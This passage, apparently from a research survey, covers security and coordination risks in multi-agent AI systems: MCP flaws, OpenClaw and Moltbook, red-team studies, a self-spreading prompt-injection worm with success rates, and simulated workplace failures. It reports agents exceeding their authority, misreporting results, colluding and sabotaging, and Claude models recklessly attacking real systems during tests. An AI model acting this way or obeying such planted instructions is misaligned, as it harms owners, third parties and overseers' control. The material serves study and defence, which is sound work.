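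The preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) describes how, in a system that combines several protocols, an attacker might get in through one and gain powers through another. For example, hostile text in a tool's output could make the invoice assistant delegate a task over A2A, and the next agent might accept it because it trusts the assistant. *Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) similarly argues that existing security frameworks overlook the point where one protocol's messages are converted into another's. These claims are plausible, but Mohiuddin's five reports are not evidence for them, because each of those flaws was in a single server.

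OX Security's dispute with Anthropic is a stronger case of a shared design problem. MCP lets an application start a local server by running a command. American Banker's *Unpatched AI flaw poses risk to banking sector* explains that Anthropic's software kits passed that command straight to the operating system, so an attacker who could change the setting containing it could run other commands. OX Security reported successful attacks on six live platforms. Anthropic declined to change the design, leaving developers to control who can alter the command. *What happens when a ‘systemic’ flaw appears in a protocol* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the researchers' estimate that 200,000 servers were vulnerable. The affected products were unrelated but had inherited the same code, so one change to the kits could have protected many of them.

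The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) do fix some flaws in its shared code. In September 2026 they fixed one in the official Python SDK that could let a malicious server steal OAuth login credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026). Applications that used the SDK remained exposed until their developers installed the new version.

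### How common are these weaknesses?

The largest count comes from the security company BlueRock, which examined more than 7,000 publicly reachable MCP servers and judged 36.7% of them, or over 2,500, vulnerable to request forgery. The sample excludes servers on private networks, and an automated scan cannot show how much harm an attacker could do through each server.

In October 2026, *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) reported 253 verified flaws in tools on 118 MCP servers. This shows that such flaws are easy to find, but it doesn't show what share of all tools have them.

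In 2025, researchers at IBM tested two products that go through formal security reviews and still got both to run commands the researchers chose on the machines hosting them. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong.

The first product was an assistant that helps developers fix bugs in GitHub projects. Anyone who could file a bug report could plant instructions in it. When a report contradicted the code, the assistant often relied on the report, so a made-up error message could influence the repair it proposed. After taking over the host machine, the researchers could access copies of other projects.

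A developer had to tag a report before the assistant would work on it, and the product's team regarded the tag as consent to everything the assistant then did. But the researchers could hide instructions in the report that the developer couldn't see on the web page and the assistant still received. As with Cursor, the person giving approval saw something different from what the model received.

Two other safeguards failed. The assistant could run only commands on an approved list, but some approved commands could start other commands. The monitoring system had been set up to look for attacks from outside, so it raised no alarm about activity from a trusted internal service.

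The second product, a platform on which customers could build their own agents, let them run almost any code. The researchers found internal certificates and data left over from earlier sessions. In one test, the model generated a warning that the code it was writing might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A model's warnings are therefore a poor substitute for limits on what its code can do.

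Both products failed, which is worrying, but two products are too few to give a reliable failure rate. Even if only 22% of such products had these weaknesses, two picked at random would both have them about 5% of the time, and these two were not picked at random. The first test also used an isolated copy of the product, with access to its code, although Eykholt and colleagues say a determined outsider could have worked out much the same. They consider most of these weaknesses familiar from older software, which supports Bishop Fox's side of the dispute.

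### When an agent harms someone outside

Agents can also cause harm through the same connections. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) considers agents that overstep their role without anyone intending it, as well as attackers who plant text or distribute bad servers.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

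The package posed the same kind of danger to anyone using that repository as postmark-mcp, although it came from a test at an AI company and not from a dishonest developer. Unlike these users, Anthropic could see the test and stop the model, but its safeguards depended on the test being closed, which was no longer true after one wrong connection.

Both the configuration mistake and the models' behaviour contributed. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, which it judged to be misaligned behaviour. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Better model testing might have revealed the recklessness earlier, but finding the test network's internet connection would have required inspecting the network itself.

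## Personal agents in public networks, 2026

In early 2026, personal agents began interacting with strangers' agents in group chats and on public websites. Many ran on OpenClaw, free software that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. People who couldn't program could install it and talk to it through ordinary messaging apps, and *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of its appeal to this. By March 2026, it had more GitHub stars than any other software project.

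### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, runs all day on the owner's computer or on a server. It connects a language model the owner chooses to tools and to apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. The owner gives the agent work by messaging it. On a personal computer, the agent can by default access all the machine's files, credentials and services.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) explains that plain text files define each agent. One sets out its personality, another its working rules, and others describe the owner and the tools. The gateway puts these files into the model's context on every turn. A memory file holds long-term notes, and a daily log records what happened. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions. This lets an owner change the agent's behaviour just by chatting with it, but a stranger who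 persuades the agent may be able to do the same.

The agent can also act without receiving a message. By default, the gateway prompts the model every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, a process known in OpenClaw as a heartbeat. Owners can schedule tasks for particular times too.

Skills, which are downloadable packages of instructions and code, add further abilities. Most of the risks of the registries in the previous section also apply to ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace for skills. According to Li, Shu and colleagues, ClawHub did not at first require anyone to review a skill's code before publication.

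Even a single OpenClaw agent is partly open by the three tests. Its owner can switch it off and read its files, but strangers write its skills, and anyone in a shared chat can add text to its context.

### What changed when the agents met

Each of these features had a precedent. AutoGPT could already run without approval, and Greshake and colleagues had planted an attack in an assistant's memory in 2023. But now, for the first time, thousands of agents with all of these features could reach each other.

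First, a hostile message could outlast its conversation. If an agent copied the message into a file that it loaded on every turn, the message became part of the agent's standing instructions. Second, agents dealt with people and other agents they knew nothing about. In a group chat, a message might come from the owner, another person or another person's agent, and the model received all of them as text in one context. Finally, agents whose owners had never met relied on the same software and marketplace, so one bad skill could reach many agents at once.

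Malicious skills soon appeared on ClawHub. Li, Shu and colleagues report that the security company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills there and identified 341, or about 12%, as malicious. Later reports raised the number to 1,184, but the investigation had widened to include more skills, so the share that were malicious did not necessarily rise.

A skill can also be unsafe without being malicious, for example if its author handled passwords carelessly. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a press report that 26% of 31,000 agent skills contained exploitable vulnerabilities. That figure covers skills for agents in general, so it can't be added to Koi Security's 12%.

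### Moltbook and its missing crowd

Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026, is a Reddit-style discussion site where only agents are supposed to post. An owner gives an agent a skill with instructions to visit the site every few hours, read, and post or comment if it has something to add. Within days, accounts on the site were debating whether they were conscious, founding a religion about crustaceans and apparently planning a private language that humans couldn't read. Elon Musk called it an early stage of the singularity.

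Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned them, an average of 88 agents each. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that anyone could register any number of agents with a simple program, and that people could post as agents because the site had no way to tell them apart. Far fewer agents were active than registered. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counts about 185,000 active agents in a dataset of more than 4 million posts, updated in October.

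Wiz learned the number of owners because Moltbook had left its database open. The site's public code contained a database key, which would have been harmless if the site had set rules for who could read which records. It hadn't, so the key gave anyone full access. Outsiders could read the login tokens of all 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses, and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of these conversations contained keys to the owners' OpenAI accounts.

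They could also edit posts. Someone who changed a popular post could have put hostile instructions into the context of every agent that read it, under the name of an account those agents had encountered before. Moltbook fixed the vulnerability in stages, finishing about three hours after Wiz first contacted it. For more than an hour of that time, the agents' tokens were secure but posts could still be edited.

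Moltbook's founder said he had left all of the site's coding to AI. Meta bought Moltbook in March, according to *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (Sobhan, 2026).

### How much of it was autonomous

Many of the most famous Moltbook posts were poor evidence of what agents do by themselves. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* notes that people had staged the post about a secret language.

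*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to measure human influence across the whole site from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while one that a person prompts will post at irregular times. Li calculated each account's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0.

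Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li treated as a sign of autonomy. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which Li treated as a sign of human influence, and the remaining 29.9% were unclear. Li also looked at who started six viral phenomena, including the religion and the hostility towards humans, and could not trace any of them to a clearly autonomous agent.

Later work supports Li's doubts about the viral posts more than it supports the percentages. *Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that very regular posting shows automation but points out that irregular posting doesn't prove a human was involved, since an agent may respond to a mention, hit a request limit, or stop because its owner closed a laptop. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers scheduled their own Moltbook agents to run every 20 minutes and still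 had to restart some sessions by hand.

*Form Without Function* (2026) reports that of the 100 most active accounts still running at the end of its data collection, 99 were irregular, with a coefficient above 0.7. Yet they typically acted every few minutes or faster, and one acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than any person can type. This analysis counted comments as well as posts and covered only extremely active accounts, so it doesn't give a corrected percentage for the whole site.

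A natural experiment on Moltbook also provides weaker evidence of human control than Li suggests. The site went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's login. When it returned, 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, which Li regards as confirmation that people were running them. But every owner had to restore the login by hand, even for an agent that otherwise ran alone, so these accounts may have returned early because their owners were attentive.

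Posting speed doesn't show whether the agents acted on their own either, because a person can write a script that posts thousands of prepared messages. Fortune (2026) quoted Wiz's Gal Nagli as saying the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ownership figures show who registered the agents, but not whether an owner wrote every post or left 88 agents running unattended.

Who wrote a hostile post often makes little difference to safety. In *When Agents Talk* (2026), the security company 10a Labs examined 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first 17 days and classified 18.3% as harmful. Most of these were manipulative or insulting, though reviewers often disagreed with the classifier about what counted as manipulative. Only 1.5% of all posts were malicious in a technical sense, such as attempts to steal credentials or get agents to run commands. That is still a lot for software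 that reads automatically, since an agent that read 50 posts at random would have had about an even chance of encountering at least one.

### Two weeks with live agents

Moltbook's records show what accounts posted, but usually not what happened on their owners' machines. Shapira and colleagues could observe both for the six OpenClaw agents they set up. Each agent had its own virtual machine and storage, and could run commands. The agents used email and two servers on Discord, a chat service. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

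Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. They wanted to show which failures were possible, not measure how often they occurred, and they didn't record every failed attempt. People prompted most of the agents' actions, partly because scheduled tasks often failed to run.

Many of the failures needed only one agent and a person who was not its owner:

- **Obeying strangers.** A researcher claimed to be in a hurry, and an agent called Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him.
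- **Leaking through an indirect request.** Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number in an email but sent the whole email, with the number in it, when asked for that instead.
- **Trusting a display name.** When a researcher changed his Discord name to match the owner's, Ash noticed that the account's user ID was different. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the false name and deleted its own memory and instruction files.
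- **Overreacting.** A researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with her approval it reset its own email program and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still on the mail server, and the owner had to set up the program again.

Ash also posted about the last of these incidents on Moltbook. Another agent then put Ash on a public list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. The accusation was wrong, but Ash's owner could not control what a stranger's agent published.

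### Failures that needed a second agent

Other failures required more than one agent. A researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages and to add a question each time. They continued for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens, and began to design a coordination protocol that nobody had requested. This cost little, but the agents' owners hadn't asked for the exchange, and neither agent had a reason to stop.

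In an earlier exchange with Ash, Flux mistook its own messages in the shared channel for those of a second copy of itself. It began publishing its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy. Flux recognized the mistake after about six minutes.

In one attack, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and save a link to it in memory. The document was on a web page that the researcher could edit, so he could add rules later without talking to Ash. Following those rules, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to Jarvis without being told to, which gave the researcher a possible way to manipulate a second agent. A filter on Ash's incoming messages might have missed the attack, because the document did not yet contain the harmful rules when Ash first received the link.

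Agreement between agents could also mislead them. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking that same Discord account, then treated each other's agreement as further confirmation. If the account had been stolen, both agents would have trusted the impostor.

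### Where the agents resisted

Five attacks in the study failed, including the one on Doug and Mira. In another, a researcher tried to get an agent to post a fake system update containing hidden instructions for other agents to send out data and spread a false alarm. The agent decoded the instructions, recognised what they would do and refused. It also ignored instructions inside an image and more than 14 attempts to claim special authority with official-looking tags. Agents refused to forge an email sender and to alter stored emails directly.

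The fifth case shows that a second agent can be an advantage, because agents can warn each other through the same channel that can carry a hostile document. Mira had agreed to a researcher's request to move a file, but Doug refused the same request. When their owner reminded them to check their email, they posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Doug then warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira adopted the stricter policy.

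These refusals came mostly when the request was openly suspicious. The successful attacks tended to look like ordinary requests from someone who was upset, in a hurry or apparently in charge.

### A worm on OpenClaw

*Agents of Chaos* shows that hostile instructions could pass between OpenClaw agents but does not measure how often they would. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this by testing a self-spreading attack on an unmodified version of OpenClaw in a private network. A trial counted as a success only if the attack stayed in the victim's configuration, took effect after a restart and was then passed on.

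The researchers ran 2,250 trials, divided equally among five models and three attack routes. The attack reached the victim through a web page, a marketplace skill or a direct message from another agent.

| Model | Web page | Marketplace skill | Direct message | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
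| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

These rates count success within up to three attempts on each victim. On the first attempt alone, success ranged from 22% with Kimi to 62% with MiniMax, so repeated attempts helped the attacker considerably. The tests did not include models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and newer versions of the five models tested may resist better.

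Zhang and colleagues also let the attack pass through up to five agents in a row. It travelled an average of 4.8 steps through skills and 4.1 through web pages, because every victim received the same file or page. It travelled only 3.0 steps through direct messages, because each agent had to rewrite the message and the wording gradually became vaguer and less commanding.

### What stopped the worm

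Warnings in the agents' own instruction files made attacks less successful but did not stop them. In tests on four of the models, the most specific warning, which told agents not to change their configuration at the request of outsiders, reduced the attack success rate from 65% to 37%. Once the attack was in the same file as the warning, however, the model had two conflicting instructions that looked equally official.

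Blocking unapproved commands stopped the harmful action in every trial. But the attack still entered the configuration in 75% of trials, and agents passed it on in 70%. An owner who looked only for harmful commands would therefore miss the infection.

Sandbox isolation stopped the attack completely. It confines an agent's tools to a temporary container, so the agent's changes to its configuration never reach the real files. It works whether or not the model recognises the attack. It would presumably also discard changes the owner wanted, which is a drawback for a product that people like to customise by chatting.

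OpenClaw already included this control, but Zhang and colleagues found no sign that people used it. They collected 104 OpenClaw configuration files from GitHub and could analyse 82. None had the sandbox switched on, and only three restricted commands. 62% required authentication, which controls who may connect to the agent but does not protect against hostile text in an authorised conversation.

Almost half of the 104 files were templates, and only 14 came from active deployments. People who publish their settings may also be less careful than those who don't. The survey is good evidence that running without a sandbox was common, but it can't show that nobody used one.

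### From a test network to 40,000 agents

OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active instances in April 2026. Zhang and colleagues used an epidemic model similar to those in earlier studies to project how the worm might spread through a population of that size. They assumed that, per cycle, each infected agent contacts five others and owners clean up 5% of infected agents. With MiniMax, each infected agent would at first infect 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others per cycle, and most of the network would be infected after seven or eight cycles. With Kimi, the number would be 5 × 0.40 = 2, and the infection would still settle at about 95% of agents.

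The success rates came from experiments, but the figure of five contacts is an assumption. The model also assumes uniform mixing, meaning that any agent is equally likely to meet any other. Many personal agents may talk only to their owners, and others belong to a few small groups, so an infection could infect a whole group without reaching another.

The trial conditions also favored the attacker. Victims ran default settings in a quiet channel, and each attempt could last up to eight exchanges. Conversations on Moltbook were much shallower. Li found that 93.8% of comments were direct replies to a post, and that agents almost never commented back. Zhang and colleagues expect a real worm to spread more slowly and succeed less often per contact.

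But lower success rates alone might not prevent an outbreak. By their formula, with five contacts per agent and 5% of infected agents cleaned up each cycle, the worm would keep spreading as long as more than about 1% of contacts succeeded. If owners cleaned up half of all infected agents each cycle, between 37% and 58% would still be infected at any time. If each agent also had only one contact per cycle, the infection would die out at the average success rate of 63%. The projection is therefore much more sensitive to how often agents meet and how quickly owners react than to which model they choose.

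It also can't show how fast any of this would happen, because a cycle has no fixed length. It assumes each owner cleans up separately, but for the most successful route, ClawHub's operators could stop new installations everywhere by removing the malicious skill. Infected agents would still need cleaning.

### Does diversity protect?

A single attack might be less likely to compromise a whole network if its agents run on different models. The worm's direct messages succeeded 96% of the time on MiniMax but only 31% on Kimi, so they would do much less damage in a network where many agents ran on Kimi. Diversity should help most against attacks designed for one model, like the image in *Agent Smith*.

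But how fast the worm spreads in a mixed network depends on the average across its models. By the arithmetic above, a network split equally among the five models would start with about 3.2 new infections per infected agent, compared with 4.2 if every agent ran on MiniMax. The mix would slow the worm but fall far short of stopping it.

Using different models also gave little protection against malicious skills from a shared marketplace. The attack through these skills succeeded 87% to 91% of the time on four of the five models and 53% of the time on the fifth, Kimi. Switching from DeepSeek to GLM-5 would have halved an owner's risk from direct messages but not reduced the risk from a malicious skill.

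Different frameworks can share the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, which has separate code and scans skills before installation. It succeeded in 57% of trials with MiniMax, compared with 91% for the same route on OpenClaw. Hermes's extra checks helped, but the basic design was similar enough for the attack to work on both. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists 31 such projects in many programming languages and treats them as variations within one design space. Some of the variations matter, since a few of these projects isolate the agent from the start.

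Models from different companies can also have similar weaknesses. GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super had separate safety training, yet attacks on each succeeded at an overall rate of 56%. Across the experiment's nine combinations of route and harmful action, the attack success rates for the two models had a correlation of about 0.98. An attacker who found a good route against one would therefore probably have found a good route against the other. The researchers ran the trials separately, so the results don't show whether both models would fail on the same individual message.

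Such overlap matters whenever people rely on several agents to check each other. If three agents each miss 10% of fraudulent messages and their errors are independent, one in a thousand will get past all three. If they always miss the same messages, one in ten will.

Different language models can't be assumed to make errors independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But the errors of larger, more accurate models were also highly correlated, even across companies, so the overlap may not disappear as models improve. The study tested models on benchmark questions and job application screening, so it is only indirect evidence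 of how agents would respond to hostile instructions.

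## Agents of different organisations and failures with no faulty part, 2025 and 2026

### How common such systems are

Anyone could connect an OpenClaw agent to strangers' agents without asking permission. Companies have moved more slowly because their risk and compliance staff have to approve new software. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents, and found two main uses. Inside companies, agents helped staff write code, do research and organise schedules, and a person or an automatic test could check the result. Agents that dealt with customers had narrow jobs, such as extracting data from submitted documents or answering questions from a handbook.

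These companies rarely set up agents to coordinate with each other. Coding tools were the main exception, since one agent often started several others for parts of a task. When a customer service system had more than one agent, a router typically passed the whole conversation to a specialist agent, so there was little chance of misunderstanding.

The consultations covered only a selection of companies in a fast-moving market, and some services that let agents trade were already running. Since January 2026, Mastercard's Agent Pay has let some Australian cardholders authorise an agent to buy for them, and the merchant and the banks can tell that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time, though the launches don't show how many people use them. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates for companies such as DHL, and Pactum's negotiate with suppliers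 for Walmart, but both still deal mostly with humans.

Agents can also interact without anyone planning it. In November, *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reported that in many of the year's cybersecurity incidents, agents had interacted through unapproved channels. It also cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that separate runs of one model had coordinated and interfered with each other through public code repositories. A company may therefore miss some of its agents' connections if it counts only those it designed.

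### Five permitted payments that broke a limit

The failures in earlier sections mostly began with a mistake, a planted error or an attacker. *EAIR*, the October 2026 study of interaction risks in business systems, also looked for failures that can occur without any of these. In one of its simulations, five customer service agents deal with the same customer in turn. Each may pay up to $20 in compensation without approval, but company policy caps the total at $40 per customer per quarter.

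In one run, the first three payments were $15, $20 and $5, which used up the $40 cap exactly. The billing agent then paid $10 and the service recovery agent paid $15, bringing the total to $65. Every payment was within the $20 limit for a single payment, so a reviewer checking only that limit would have found nothing wrong.

The $20 individual limits don't guarantee the $40 cap, because five agents paying $20 once each would spend $100. To guarantee the cap through individual limits alone, the company would have to lower them to $8. But in this simulation a customer's satisfaction rose only if a payment reached $10 to $15, depending on the complaint, so no agent could then settle a complaint by itself. Software that keeps a running total and blocks any payment that would take it above $40 could enforce the cap without lowering the individual limits. It would have to check the total and record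 the payment in a single step. Otherwise, two agents could both read a total of $25, calculate that a $15 payment would bring it to $40, and each pay, bringing it to $55.

It is debatable whether any part of this run was faulty. The last two agents had looked up the total before they paid, and the company handbook contained both the cap and a rule against splitting payments to get around it. They broke the cap, which the software didn't enforce, while staying within the limit that it did. The researchers still count this as an interaction failure because the overrun depended on payments by several agents. "No faulty part" fits better when no agent can see the total, which is more likely when the agents belong to different companies.

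The researchers also made the failure fairly likely. The simulated customer kept asking for money and did not mention earlier payments. Checking the payment history took six simulated minutes, and agents had only six to ten minutes per complaint to meet their target. Real call centres have similar pressures, but the simulation's failure rate is not an estimate for real companies.

### Failure rates and repairs in five simulated workplaces

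*EAIR* has five of these simulations, which its authors call micro-worlds. Ten models ran in each.

| Simulated task | Failure | Runs with the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Compensating a customer | Payments together exceeded the cap | 47 of 60 (78%) |
| Reporting the cause of an outage | The reviewer officially blamed an outside vendor, as a powerful vice-president had wrongly claimed | 24 of 120 (20%) |
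| Offering a discount | The email to the customer misstated whether the company had approved the discount or begun the approval process | 38 of 150 (25%) |
| Answering a planning question from confidential records | Restricted information reached an employee who was not allowed to see it | 70 of 90 (78%) |
| Reviewing a contract | The job went to a reviewer without access to the necessary policies | 149 of 240 (62%) |

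In the outage simulation, reviewers blamed the vendor in only 1.7% of runs when the same claim came from an intern. A follow-up tried to separate the effect of the vice-president's title from the effect of having power to affect the reviewer's career. Power raised the error rate by 25 percentage points and the title did not raise it, but with only 48 runs the difference could be due to chance.

The discount simulation shows how a statement can change as agents pass it on. A finance manager said in a meeting that he was personally inclined to support the discount, but the pricing committee had not considered it. The customer database offered only four status labels, and none fitted. Later agents recorded the discount as further along than it was. Handoffs also gave the company chances to catch the error, and the false information did not reach the customer in 60 of the 96 runs where it appeared.

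In the simulation with confidential records, an assistant that could not access them asked a specialist agent that could. The specialist could have asked what the employee was allowed to see, but never did in the 90 runs. In the contract simulation, three possible reviewers described their own abilities. On average, relying on these descriptions was hardly better than choosing a reviewer at random, which would have missed the right one 67% of the time.

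No model was safest in all five simulations. GPT-5.6 Terra sent 17% of contracts to the wrong reviewer, compared with 92% for Mistral Large 3, but it let restricted information through in six of nine runs.

The researchers then tried to repair the workflows without changing the models or the tasks. One agent diagnosed each failure from the logs, another changed the workflow's code, and a third reviewed the change. In the confidential records case, the software now passed the employee's permissions along with the question. In the outage case, it checked the evidence independently before anything entered the official record.

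In 20 new runs of each repaired workflow, the original failure occurred three times in 100 runs, always in the discount simulation. These runs all used one model setup, so the result isn't directly comparable with the rates in the table. New audits found 30 other problems, about half of them related interaction risks. The repairs worked well against the failures they targeted but did not make the workflows safe in general. They also required access to the code that connected all the agents, which a company has only if it owns the whole system.

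### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts failures between agents into three categories. In miscoordination, agents that share a goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents have different goals. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should not, as when competing sellers keep prices high.

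Agents can miscoordinate even when they have the same principal. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company chatbot that passes on a request for a flight to Sydney without saying where the employee is. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Such mistakes are more likely when the agents have different owners, because two companies may use a word such as "deadline" or "authorised" differently even when their agents fill in the same form.

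Agents with the same principal can also conflict. A company might reward one agent for keeping customers and another for limiting refunds. But the company can change those targets if they cause trouble, whereas nobody has the authority to remove the opposing interests of a buyer and a supplier.

Conflict between agents can cause harm even if none is hostile. Reid and colleagues describe experiments by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared a renewable resource, such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the models usually depleted it quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. A single owner of all the agents could ration the resource, but when the agents have different owners, a company that tells its agent to hold back may just leave more for the others.

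Collusion is harmful when someone relies on the agents to act independently. Within one company, a purchasing agent and a budget agent might approve each other's requests without proper checks, a risk that *EAIR* lists but does not test. Price collusion in a market requires rival sellers, so it normally involves different principals.

Sellers' agents can settle on high prices without exchanging messages. If rivals match every price cut, an agent gains little by cutting its price, and if they also follow price rises, it does better by keeping its price high. Every agent may be following its instruction to maximise profit. Customers pay the higher prices, so the sellers have little reason to look for a fault. Reid and colleagues cite work by Assad and colleagues on pricing algorithms, which were not language models, at German petrol stations. In local markets with two or three competitors,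 margins rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted the algorithms.

*Guardrails Between Agents* reports that an Anthropic study found all three kinds of failure in agents running on Claude models. Groups of agents failed to use facts that only one member had, agents with incompatible goals went as far as sabotage, and pricing agents colluded. Agents running on the same model also tended to make the same choices, so many of them could make the same poor decision.

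### A simulated market for buyers' and sellers' agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when both sides of a market use agents. The team, mostly from Microsoft, simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. In one version, the businesses were restaurants, and a customer might want flautas from one with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent would search a directory, question restaurants' agents, receive offers and pay for one. In a second version, the businesses were contractors.

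The researchers scored each purchase by the customer's gain, U = V × F − P. P is the price, and V is the order's value to the customer, which the researchers set at twice the average price. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. If flautas cost $11 on average, V is $22. Buying them for $10 gains the customer $12 at a suitable restaurant but loses $10 at one without live music, so an agent has to ask about more than the price.

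When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers. With an ordinary search, agents running on the main commercial models did less well, but still better than always buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with its usual settings. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from.

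The researchers also let some businesses put deceptive text in their descriptions: fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about competitors, and prompt injections telling agents to choose that business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it, and GPT-4.1 did nearly as well. Gemini 2.5 Flash was vulnerable mainly to an injection that claimed an emergency. With GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, injections often redirected all payments to the dishonest business. Fake awards and reviews were also particularly effective on the two small models.

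Every model was biased towards early offers, including those that resisted manipulation. The first offer to arrive won 60% to 100% of the time, while in most cases the third almost never won. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, but in at least one case it was only about 4.5-fold, with GPT-4.1 choosing the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

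A customer loses nothing by accepting the first of several equally good offers. But if customers accept the first offer even when a later one is better, businesses gain more by answering quickly than by improving their quality or price, and answering quickly breaks no rule. The experiment doesn't show businesses starting to compete on speed, because the simulated businesses did not learn from earlier sales.

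The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The agents represented parties with different interests, but one team ran them all and could read every message. Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses to mistakes by the customers' agents, not to agents having the wrong incentives.

### What a single owner can do and separate owners cannot

Reid and colleagues describe four governance practices that become harder when agents interact: attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation.

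Attribution means working out which agent caused an outcome and who is responsible for it. A company that owns every agent can give each running copy its own identity, make a named person responsible for that copy, and keep all the logs together. This would be enough to reconstruct the compensation case, although the logs would not show a single cause, because the overrun came from several payments.

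When agents of two companies interact, each company normally has only its own part of the record. The companies can agree to share logs and sign them cryptographically, which makes later changes detectable but doesn't prove that a recorded action took place. Deng and colleagues note that online services could previously rely on human users to supply identity and authority, and that developers now have to build both into exchanges between machines. In an open environment, nobody issues identities that every participant accepts, so an agent that cheats can return under another name.

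Authorisation means ensuring that an agent acts only within the authority its principal gave it. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on computer hardware. During several days of negotiation, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal for more than $10,000.

A software error is much harder to undo when another company has acted on it. If both agents worked for one company, a manager could reverse the order. A separate supplier may already have shipped the goods, so the buyer has to ask it to cancel or go through the marketplace's dispute process.

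Oversight means that people can follow what agents are doing and intervene. A company that owns all the agents can in principle read every message, but agents produce far more than people can review. Reviewers who face constant approval requests may start to approve them by reflex. The company can test for this by adding requests with known errors and counting how many its reviewers catch.

When different sellers' agents settle on high prices, staff at each company see only a series of sensible price changes, so more attentive reviewers would not solve the problem. Someone who can see all the prices, such as a marketplace operator, has a better chance of spotting the pattern. An open environment has no such operator, and nobody there can require agents to keep using language that people understand if they drift towards a more efficient shorthand.

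Evaluation tests whether a system is fit for its purpose. Because individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, the test has to include all of them together. One owner can arrange this, as *EAIR* did in simulation, but the tests need many repetitions because the same starting conditions can lead to different outcomes, and each added agent greatly increases the number of situations to cover.

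A company usually can't put another company's agent into its own test system. It can build imitations, but these are only as accurate as its guesses about the real agent. The real agent may also behave differently when real money is at stake.

Tests also go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes a test against a handful of rivals and six months later competes with dozens whose tactics have changed. The tools agents use are changing quickly too. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the share of tools on MCP servers that showed signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

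### Whether general capability could arise in a network

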